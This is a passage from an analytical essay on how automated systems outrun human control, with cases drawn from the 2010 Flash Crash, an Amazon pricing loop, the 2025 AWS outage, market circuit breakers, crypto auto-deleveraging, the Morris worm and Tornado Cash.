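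Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, thought that the links between markets had made matters worse. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), his statement on the official report, described arbitrageurs carrying the disruption from one market to the next within minutes. If he was right, looser links would be a remedy, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen's account implies that the links needed to be more dependable. Both accounts could be right, since arbitrageurs could have spread the early selling and then withdrawn.

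In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Sarao had modified commercial trading software to practise "spoofing", which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. A large false offer to sell can persuade other traders that the price is about to fall. Just before the crash Sarao had about $200 million of such orders in the E-mini market, and his software changed or replaced them 19,000 times. The CFTC considered him significantly responsible for the surplus of sell orders that preceded the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, but the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

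Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. Their draft study used every change to the E-mini order book, timed to the nearest thousandth of a second. The book contained a large surplus of sell orders like Sarao's, but these were at prices well above the market. On various sample days, surpluses so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They found that the large sale and the nervous market were enough to explain the crash. Because the trading programs' rules are secret, they could not rule out that some programs were watching for distant orders and withdrew because of Sarao's.

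They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. On a day like that, any of millions of small actions might have triggered it. If one man with modified software did set off a trillion-dollar fall, the market was even more fragile than the official account implies.

Even the recovery has two explanations. Regulators credited the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in the index fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, as the rules required, and prices started to recover immediately after. Traders may have stayed away because they did not trust their data, then returned once they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary and said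 the pause might also have been necessary.

The dispute may never end, because investigators cannot rerun the afternoon with one suspected cause removed. But these accounts differ mostly over what started the fall and which links failed. None of them identifies a person who could see the whole market and correct it within those minutes. The closest thing to such a control was CME's stop logic, which was chosen in advance and covered only CME's own exchange. The stock exchanges had no common pause for individual shares and adopted one only afterwards. The market as a whole was therefore beyond effective control partly because nobody had yet built a control for it, so this case does not show that building one was impossible.

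### A loop that took a day to go round

A loop of this kind does not need fast machines. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used pricing rules that raised each other's prices, in a loop that a person could have followed with a pocket calculator. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.268, which was the product of two factors, and each seller had chosen only one of them. As in the toy model, the price grew because the multiplier was above 1.

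Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on how embryos develop. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that he found 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), he watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. Ten rounds of repricing, each multiplying the higher price by 1.268, take it from $2.2 million to the final $23.7 million, so the two pricing programs completed about one round a day.

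At that pace, either seller had more than a week to step in while Eisen watched, and presumably several weeks before that. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the loop ended when one seller noticed. Either could have prevented it by setting a maximum price, which takes one line of code. Their stopping time was long only because neither was looking. The harm was slight, since used copies were still cheap. So the case is poor evidence that people cannot control what two rules do together.

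### One company's own programs

The booksellers were strangers, and so were most of the traders in the Flash Crash. The same trouble can arise within a single company, even though it can inspect all the parts and give orders to everyone who runs them. In October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses, had an outage in northern Virginia that lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start to a timing fault between two copies of the same program.

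DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan of which machines should receive the database's traffic, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, carry out the plans. AWS runs three so the work can continue if one fails.

Shortly before midnight on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had confirmed at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. While it worked through its list, another Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its own, and the other Enactor deleted the older plan because it was many versions out of date. The deletion removed every address for the database and left the records in a state that no Enactor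 could repair.

Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure. A separate system then failed to recover. It keeps a temporary record, called a lease, for each physical server it manages, and it needs the database to renew these leases. Leases had been expiring all night, and when the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before it could complete them. It put the failed attempts back in the queue, which kept it from catching up. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers cut the flow of incoming work and began restarting machines, and just over an hour later all the leases were in place.

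The delays then spread to the equipment that distributes traffic among servers. New machines came into service before their network settings arrived, so even healthy ones failed automatic health checks. The checks took working machines out of service, restored them when they passed the next test, and then removed them again. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy machines back. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m. Outside Amazon, heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was crippled for hours.

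AWS had formal control of every part throughout, and its engineers switched some parts off. Afterwards it disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. So the company could stop its automation, but it could not effectively control the harm to its customers that night. No rival firm or conflict of goals was involved, and AWS mentions no learned model in its explanation. Common ownership made the repair easier because nobody had to negotiate over who could turn off what, but it had not helped AWS find the fault beforehand.

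### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. He called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they result from how the system is built.

Perrow named two properties that make a system prone to normal accidents. Complex interactions are sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one part's output feeds directly into the next, with little slack and little time to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact, and it may also make people overconfident. The AWS outage fits this description. The company had three Enactors for safety, and the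 fault could occur only because there was more than one.

The bookselling loop does not fit Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The interaction was simple and there was plenty of time to intervene, so controlled parts can make an uncontrolled whole without complexity or tight coupling. Knight Capital also fits poorly, since a second person checking the installation could probably have prevented the accident. Perrow denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident, because he blamed deliberate wrongdoing by financiers. By the same reasoning, the Flash Crash would be a less typical example if Sarao's spoofing had been its main cause.

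High-reliability theory starts from organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers found that these organisations look hard for small failures and report them. They distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily work. They also prepare to recover from surprises, and in an emergency they let the person who knows most take charge, whatever their rank. If the theory is right, good management can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems safe.

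The two schools are hard to test against each other because Perrow began with a disaster and his opponents began with good safety records, which may partly reflect luck. Perrow thought society should give up technologies whose risks outweigh their benefits, and he argued for closing every nuclear plant in the United States. High-reliability researchers would instead improve the people and procedures. But many of the organisations they admire are public bodies with no competitors, whereas a trading firm that spends heavily on safety may lose business to firms that spend less.

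Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, applied both theories to automated markets. They drew on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, and on repeated visits to Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff. They concluded that automated markets have both of Perrow's properties because trading is fast and programs and exchanges are linked in many ways. They also found that individual firms could make themselves much more reliable.

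Tyler Capital was their example of a reliable firm. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that the firm used to monitor its trading in Chicago. The network supplier had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not break both. Tyler's trading program, which used machine learning, ran on a computer next to the exchange and continued to work normally. The firm could still monitor it through a slower tool provided by the exchange, but the head of trading decided that this was not good enough and used the kill switch. The firm stayed out of the market until the connection returned about twelve hours later, then checked its orders with extra care.

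Tyler's staff treated the loss of good information as a reason to stop, whereas Knight's staff did not treat their 97 e-mails as one. Even so, Tyler's staff took almost 30 minutes to decide, and Knight's whole disaster took 45. Min and Borch think a more urgent fault would have produced a quicker response, but they conclude that firms need automatic safeguards as well as good habits. They also acknowledge that Tyler is not typical. It had gone further than most of the firms they studied, and it let them use its name, perhaps because it wanted to set an example. Their observations show what a careful firm can do, but are little evidence of how many firms do it.

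### When careful firms make a crash worse

Min and Borch's most important finding is that a safeguard can protect a firm while harming the market. Trading firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange and compare it with the slower public feed. If the two differ, the firm may be trading on false prices, so a careful firm stops trading. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feed was on average about 0.008 seconds late, but its public data on several shares was more than 20 seconds late. Many firms' programs detected the mismatch and stopped trading. Each withdrawal was prudent, but together they removed buyers from a market already short of them. The regulators did not consider these pauses a dominant cause of the crash, but Min and Borch side with researchers who think they mattered more.

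CME's stop logic guards against standing instructions to sell, which cause a similar problem. They stay hidden until they take effect, so no firm can tell how many are waiting just below the current price. A firm could not find out by improving its own management, and if more firms used these instructions as a precaution, the chain of sales could become longer.

This argument is stronger than the claim that markets are complicated, because it implies that a market could collapse even if a regulator had inspected every firm and found them all well run. But it does not apply to every safeguard. A limit that blocks a mistaken $444 billion order protects both the firm and the market. Safeguards are dangerous when they make many firms sell or withdraw on the same signal.

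One remedy Min and Borch discuss is to require some firms to stay in the market. Specialists on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange once had a duty to buy when prices were falling, even at a loss. By contrast, the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires market makers in derivatives (contracts such as futures, whose value depends on the price of something else) to be present for only half a normal trading day. CME's Amsterdam market has the same requirement but lifts it in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility. Market makers may therefore leave when a large seller most needs them.

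Some evidence suggests that people with such duties can help. *Blended Automation* (2020), a study of how the New York exchange brought algorithms onto its trading floor between 2003 and 2012, concluded that automation which preserved the floor's social structure was more resilient in the Flash Crash. But if the exchange's slower auctions drove orders away, it may have steadied its own trading while making matters worse elsewhere. A duty to keep trading also conflicts with the purpose of a kill switch. If Tyler Capital had been strictly required to keep trading in February 2017, it would have had to continue without being able to see properly what its program was doing.

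## How often markets outrun people, and what trading halts achieve

People could watch the Flash Crash of 2010 as it happened, even if nobody could correct it in time. Smaller collapses end before anyone can notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 extreme events, an average of more than ten per trading day. They reported this in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) and published the work in a journal as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

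An event counted as a crash if a share's price moved down at least ten times before moving up and fell by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern in the opposite direction. Some events lasted only 25 milliseconds.

### The claim of an all-machine market

Johnson and colleagues argued that the market behaves differently at these speeds. They tested whether the sizes of crashes and spikes followed a power law, in which events twice as large are always rarer by the same proportion. Events that lasted more than a second fitted this pattern well, but the fit broke down as the researchers included shorter ones. They estimated that the change occurred at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

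They compared these thresholds with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice something and physically react. They concluded that below these durations the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which only programs set prices.

They also offered a model of why prices should jump around so much in this phase. Each of N traders chooses among simple strategies that respond to the last m price movements, and the market has 2^(m+1) strategies in total. With m = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, so 100 traders rarely pick the same one. With m = 3 there are only 16, or about six traders for each. Very fast programs have little time to process past price movements, so m is small, and many of them buy or sell together without coordinating. The typical price movement grows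 in proportion to N when strategies are this crowded, but only roughly with the square root of N when they are not, in which case four times as many traders only double it.

The match with human reaction times is weaker evidence than it looks. A person can respond to a sudden sound in about 140 milliseconds, while an ordinary motorist may take a second, so almost any threshold in that range would match the reaction time for some human task. The data also recorded prices but not traders' identities, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledged might be needed to choose between their explanation and others.

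### Orders that sweep through one exchange

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, found a more ordinary explanation in the rules for routing orders. They examined the 5,140 events from four turbulent months (September to November 2008 and May 2010), which contained more than a quarter of all the events from 2006 to 2011.

US rules forbid a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, but they don't protect orders there at less favourable prices. A trader in a hurry can use an "intermarket sweep order", sending other exchanges enough orders to take the shares on offer at their best prices and sending everything else to one exchange.

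Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $20.00. B also has buyers for 5,000 shares at $19.99, while A's next buyers want 100 shares at $19.90 and 100 at $19.70. Someone who wants to sell 400 shares at once sends 100 to B and 300 to A. The price on A falls by 1.5%, to $19.70, although B still has buyers at $19.99.

Golub and colleagues classified 68% of the events as started by sweep orders. In another 5%, an exchange's own automatic routing had a similar effect, and 28% fitted neither description. The routing rule applies to buyers and sellers alike, so it could cause both spikes and crashes. Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a faulty rule could be responsible, because spikes were about as common as crashes, but that is a good argument only against a rule limited to falling prices.

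This explanation also makes a short event weaker evidence that a machine made the decision. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, over 58 trades in less than 400 milliseconds. All but the first trade carried the sweep-order label. A program may have decided to sell, but a person could also have spent all morning deciding and then pressed a button. The duration shows how fast the exchange matched the orders, so it is little evidence of who chose to send them.

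Golub and colleagues still suspected that high-frequency traders caused the crashes, because the crashes were so fast and ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders, but they presented this as speculation. Britain's FCA could see which kinds of firm traded during similar events in the shares of 350 large and medium-sized companies between January 2014 and June 2015. On average, firms that trade mainly for clients appeared to drive the price, though some of them may use technology similar to that of high-frequency traders.

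### Fast traders under stress

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found little evidence that high-frequency traders cause extreme movements. On average, they supplied liquidity when a single share moved sharply, by trading against the imbalance that other traders had created, but they took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares moved sharply at once.

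A firm that buys one falling share can protect itself by selling similar shares that have not fallen. This is harder when all of them are falling, and firms that keep their holdings small soon reach their limits. Whatever the reason, these firms' good behaviour in thousands of single-share events is poor evidence of how they will behave in a general collapse, when other investors need them most.

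Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, agree that there is no evidence of fast traders triggering the shocks. But they found that these firms made the shocks worse by adding to the imbalance as the price moved. They warn that the results depend heavily on how researchers select the events, which may explain part of the disagreement.

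A thin order book may matter more than the kind of trader. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied almost the same definition as Johnson's team to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of 2014 and 2021. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events happened in one share, American Airlines, on 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back. The totals therefore don't show that machine instability nearly tripled.

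Most events came just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or just after it closed at 4:00 p.m., when there are often few orders in the book. The difference between buying and selling prices also tended to widen before an event. Larger jumps tended to follow less trading, so a modest order had often met a gap in the book. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it does not matter whether people or programs cancelled the missing orders. This is a reasonable interpretation, but they infer it from similar patterns in different years and did not observe the traders.

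The researchers also measured how far prices recovered. If a share falls from $50.00 to $49.50 and rises to $49.90 after 60 trades, it has recovered 80% of the fall. A few shares recovered after a single trade, but most stayed near their most extreme price at first. Within 50 to 100 trades, it was usually clear whether a share would recover almost completely or only in part.

### What a count of fast events can show

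Nobody can interrupt a fall that lasts 400 milliseconds. But effective control concerns harm, which a count of fast events does not measure. In the Goldman Sachs case, 86,000 shares traded and the price immediately returned to its earlier level. If every share had sold at the lowest price, the sellers would have lost about $163,000 compared with the price before the fall. The real loss was smaller because they sold on the way down. Whoever sent the sweep order had also chosen speed over price.

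Other fast events did lasting damage. BATS, an exchange operator, began selling its own shares to the public on 23 March 2012 at $15.25. Within 1.5 seconds the price dropped to a fraction of a cent, and BATS withdrew the shares from trading later that day. The count could include this event and the previous one as one crash each. A fixed threshold of 0.8% also counts more events in a month like October 2008, when prices were already swinging sharply.

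These events may have wider effects. Golub and colleagues found that the average gap between the best buying and selling prices across the market rose from 0.24% of the share price in the minute before an event to 0.58% in the minute after, so anyone who traded in that minute paid more. To show a loss of control, a study would have to add up such costs and check whether safeguards had limited them. A count of these events also leaves out slow failures. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trading, for example, lasted too long to be counted.

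Some exchanges have tried slowing trading down. In 2016 US regulators allowed a new exchange to delay orders by 350 microseconds, using a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. Johnson (2017) wrote in *To slow, or not to slow?* that nobody knew what such delays would do to the market as a whole. The delay can help a slower program compete with a faster one, but it is nearly 3,000 times shorter than a second, so people have no chance to step in.

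### Price limits and circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading for minutes, in the hope that people will find errors, look for news and place new orders before prices fall further. This delays the harm until people can respond, but it doesn't shorten the stopping time.

American exchanges have separate rules for single shares and for the whole market. The single-share rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and forbids trades outside it. For example, if a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can sell them below $95. If the best price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The rule would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades in 2010.

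South Korea also has a "sidecar", which stops only program trading. According to *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026), the United States introduced sidecars after the 1987 crash but abandoned them in 1999. *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the stages of Korea's full trading halt.

| Rule | What sets it off | What happens |
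|---|---|---|
| US, single share | Price reaches a band of 5% for most large companies, or 10% for most others; wider for very cheap shares and for many shares near the close | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays there for 15 seconds |
| US, whole market | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | 15-minute halt at 7% and 13%, except late in the day; market closes at 20% |
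| Korea, program trading | Futures on the KOSPI 200 share index move 5% from the previous close, for a minute | Program orders in that direction stop for five minutes |
| Korea, whole market | The main KOSPI index falls 8%, 15% or 20% | 20-minute halt and 10-minute auction at 8% and 15%; market closes at 20% |
| Hong Kong, single share | A major share's price is about to move too far from its level five minutes earlier | Trading continues for five minutes within a price band |

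The rules are based on different assumptions about the cause. A sidecar helps if programs are spreading a disturbance from futures to shares, but does little if people want to sell. Hong Kong's rule lets buyers and sellers keep setting prices within limits, whereas a full halt leaves them with no current price.

### The record of halts

On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese shares, US shares opened sharply lower. The single-share rule paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly exchange-traded funds. The S&P 500 never fell by 7%, so the market-wide halt did not apply.

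The pauses spread some of the disruption from shares to the funds that held them. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying the fund when it trades below that value and selling the shares. They could not do this safely while some of the shares were paused or had not yet opened, because they could not value or sell them. Many held back, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. When a fund reopened at a misleading price, the new price band formed around that price, so even a recovery could trigger another pause. Each pause followed its rule, much as the futures exchange's safeguards had in 2010, but nobody had designed the rules for so many pauses at once. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

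The market-wide halt had an easier test in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so it fell further after three of the halts. It never reached the second threshold, and trading resumed in an orderly way. The halts worked as pauses, but they cannot be expected to stop prices falling when there is a good reason for the fall, as there was in the pandemic. Nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without them.

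South Korea has had many more cases in 2026. Im counted 49 sidecars on the main market by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008 (*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026). A sidecar can follow a sharp rise as well as a fall, so 49 sidecars does not mean 49 crashes. The exchange's tenth full halt of the year came on 6 November, when the index was down more than 8% by 9:03 a.m. (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

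On 28 July, the exchange used both safeguards during the same fall. The index opened 5.26% lower, and the exchange stopped program selling for five minutes. After the fall passed 8%, it halted the whole market. Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports that the index closed down 10.84%, about 3% below its level when the halt began. The exchange used both safeguards again the next day.

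Critics told Lee that a five-minute limit on program trading is unlikely to change what investors want to do. The economist Shin Se-don said that prices had risen abnormally and that a correction was inevitable. If Shin is right, investors were selling technology shares for their own reasons, which a pause could not correct, so the sidecars did not fail on 28 July. But their frequent use suggests that the thresholds, which date from 2001, are no longer reached only in emergencies. Im adds that the rule cannot distinguish a market in danger of breaking down from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade.

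### Rushing to trade before a halt

The prospect of a halt can also bring forward the selling that the halt is meant to slow. Suppose the index is down 7.5% and a fund must raise cash today. If trading stops when the fall reaches 8%, the fund may be unable to sell for half an hour, and the price may be lower afterwards. The fund therefore has a reason to sell now, and its sale pushes the index closer to the 8% limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In theoretical models, it can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

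In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when a leading index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in a couple of minutes. The two thresholds were so close that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had a strong reason to do so quickly, before the market closed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

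The magnet effect is hard to measure, because an index that has fallen 7% is usually falling fast already. Faster selling near the threshold could be a rush to sell before the halt or just continued panic. A researcher would need to compare similar falls with and without a threshold nearby. Lee attributes the worry about Korea's sidecars to critics, who offer no such comparison. China's case is suggestive, but investors there were also reacting to a falling currency.

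### Forced selling without a common halt

Cryptocurrency markets trade day and night and, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025*, lack the automatic halts common in other markets. On 10 October 2025 the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese goods, and prices collapsed. Exchanges forcibly closed positions worth more than $19 billion within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), affecting at least 1.6 million accounts, according to SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*. Most of the $19 billion was borrowed exposure, so traders' own losses on these positions were much smaller.

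Much of this trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Chitra explains how forced selling works in *Autodeleveraging* (2025). A trader deposits $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000. If the price falls by 9%, she has lost $900, and the exchange's program closes the position while $100 of her deposit remains. But if the price falls so fast that the program can sell only at 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200, and someone else must cover the $200 that exceeds her deposit.

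Exchanges keep reserve funds to cover losses that exceed a trader's collateral. If these funds run out, a program closes the positions of profitable traders, usually starting with those who have the highest combination of profit and borrowing. This process is called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that where customers hold their own coins, an exchange often cannot recover the money later by human decision, so it needs a rule that takes effect immediately.

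On Hyperliquid, an exchange whose records are public, this rule closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies three waves between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, the largest about $387 million. Chitra, who works for a firm that advises cryptocurrency businesses on risk, estimates that the rule took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than necessary.

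*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses the same records to test whether the selling was a runaway chain reaction. As in the toy model of the Flash Crash, selling runs away if each forced sale causes more than its own value in further forced sales. In the first half-hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced about $19.5 million of further sales. The multiplier was therefore about 0.2, far below the runaway threshold of 1.

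A rough check gives a similar result. Forced sales on the order book totalled $733 million, only 14% more than the $644 million in the first half-hour. But in this check, all sales in the first half-hour are counted as the original shock, even though a chain reaction on an exchange run by programs could go through many rounds in that time. The estimate from prices does not have this weakness, though it averages over a period when conditions changed from minute to minute.

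Hyperliquid's reserve also suppressed the chain reaction. It absorbed about 63% of the forced selling, which kept those sales off the order book. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales. The safeguard acted faster than any person could, and on this evidence it limited the harm to prices.

The multiplier covers only one exchange. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower prices on Binance, a much larger exchange, and force sales there, which then lower prices on Hyperliquid. Nobody has measured this wider loop, and Garcia Seuma's companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), explains that Binance no longer publishes records of individual forced sales.

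Heavy borrowing by cryptocurrency traders could by itself explain much of the damage on 10 October, so the day is a poor test of what happens to a market without halts. By Chitra's figures, some cryptocurrency exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the deposit, compared with about 10 to 15 times for index futures in Chicago. A halt on one exchange might also have made things worse for its customers, who would have been unable to trade there while prices kept falling elsewhere. To work like a stock market's circuit breaker, a halt would have had to cover exchanges in many countries that answer to no common authority.

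Auto-deleveraging and a halt also protect different people. A halt gives all traders time to reconsider, whereas auto-deleveraging protects the exchange by closing some traders' positions without asking them. Suppose an investor owns $1 million of a coin and has sold futures of the same value to protect herself against a fall in its price. If the exchange closes the futures halfway through a fall, she has no protection for the rest of it, even though she borrowed little and made no mistake.

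## Systems that cannot be switched off and systems that nobody switches off

A stock exchange can halt trading because it runs the machines that match the orders. More generally, a misbehaving program will be switched off only if it has an owner, the owner has kept the power to stop it, and somebody uses that power in time. Each of these conditions has failed in at least one well-documented case, so the common reassurance that an owner can always switch a program off is wrong.

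### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the evening of 2 November 1988. According to Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), the internet had 60,000 computers at the time. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) reports that the worm infected 10% of the internet's computers, which would be about 6,000.

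Morris had designed the worm to spread without drawing attention. When a copy reached a machine, it checked for another copy, and normally one of the two would stop running. But an administrator could have protected a machine by faking the sign of an existing copy, so Morris made the worm keep running regardless one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. If a computer received 70 visits in an hour, about ten extra copies would keep running. These extra copies severely slowed machines across the country.

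Morris knew within hours that the worm was out of control, but he had no way to recall it. A friend at Harvard posted an anonymous message for him explaining how to stop it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help.

Other people contained the worm. Groups at several universities captured copies and analysed them. According to *Crisis and aftermath* (Spafford, 1989), researchers had published several ways to contain and remove the worm by early the next day. Administrators then closed the weaknesses it used and cleared the copies from their machines. Even so, the worm disrupted normal work and connections for many days, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*.

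Nobody could switch off the whole worm, because each administrator controlled only one machine. Restarting a computer removed the copies on it, but a neighbouring machine could then infect it again. Restarting helped only once thousands of people knew what else to do, so the time it took to stop the worm depended mainly on how fast they could share information. Eichin and Rochlis, of the MIT group, thought that the people involved had acted swiftly and effectively. Those people were also lucky that the worm did not destroy files. If it had, instructions published the next morning would have come too late for many victims.

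### The Tornado Cash contracts

Morris never had the power to recall his worm, but the developers of Tornado Cash had a comparable power over their program and deliberately gave it up.

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many independent computers keep jointly. Besides payments, the ledger can store programs called smart contracts, which run whenever a user sends them the right input. Anyone can follow payments from one account to the next, so some users want to hide where their money came from. Tornado Cash's contracts hide the source by pooling deposits. A user pays in 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, and receives a kind of password, which she later uses to withdraw 100 ether to a new account. An observer can easily connect the two accounts if she is the only depositor, but if five people have each paid in 100 ether, the observer has a one-in-five chance of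 guessing which of them made the withdrawal.

The developers uploaded the contracts in 2019 and could at first change most of them. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed their ability to change at least 20 contracts, including the pools. Since then nobody has been able to edit or delete those contracts.

North Korean hackers used the pools to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with the contracts. Six users sued. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him.

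In November 2024 a federal appeals court decided for the users. The 1977 sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote for the court that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership requires at least some control, such as the ability to keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine is different because its owner can unplug it. Even if the developers had wanted to stop North Korea from using the pools, he wrote, they "would be powerless to stop them". He also rejected the Treasury's descriptions of the pools as contracts or services, because a contract needs two parties and no human effort went into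 running the pools.

The judges were interpreting one word in a statute, so their ruling doesn't establish that the harm was beyond anyone's control. Willett noted that the pools hide a payment only if enough people are using them at the same time. If sanctions frighten most users away, the remaining ones become easier to trace, even though the code is unchanged. Sanctions could therefore weaken the service without stopping it. But Willett also pointed out that they did not stop the North Koreans from getting their money out.

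The law has since moved further away from targeting the contracts themselves. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) told the lower court that the department had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The department cited its review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, as quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It argued that the delisting left the court nothing to decide. Within days, the users replied that the department could not avoid a judgment this way, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes. The court agreed in April and barred the department from enforcing the sanctions.

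US regulators and Congress have not filled the gap either. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, announced in October 2026 that it was withdrawing a proposed rule on such mixing services. Willett had suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law. According to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026), a much broader cryptocurrency bill was still pending in late October after a motion to take it up failed 49 to 50.

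Prosecutors have had more success against the developers of Tornado Cash. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges. Punishing the developers may discourage others from building similar systems, but it can't switch off Tornado Cash.

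The ruling may encourage programmers to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep a way to amend their contracts, as some legislation requires, may expose those contracts to sanctions. A programmer who keeps an off switch would then be in a worse legal position than one who removes it. Given how the court read "property", it had no obvious way to avoid this result, but a legislature could avoid it.

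### How Ethereum's users reversed a theft

No single person could alter the pools, as Willett said, but Ethereum's users had shown eight years earlier that they can change almost anything on the ledger if enough of them act together.

In the spring of 2016, investors put about $150 million of ether into a fund called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". It had no managers; smart contracts held the money, and the investors were to vote on how to spend it. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly before the program updated his or her balance, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund had no off switch, and in a narrow sense its program had followed its own rules. But one of those rules kept the money in a separate account for several weeks before the attacker could spend it.

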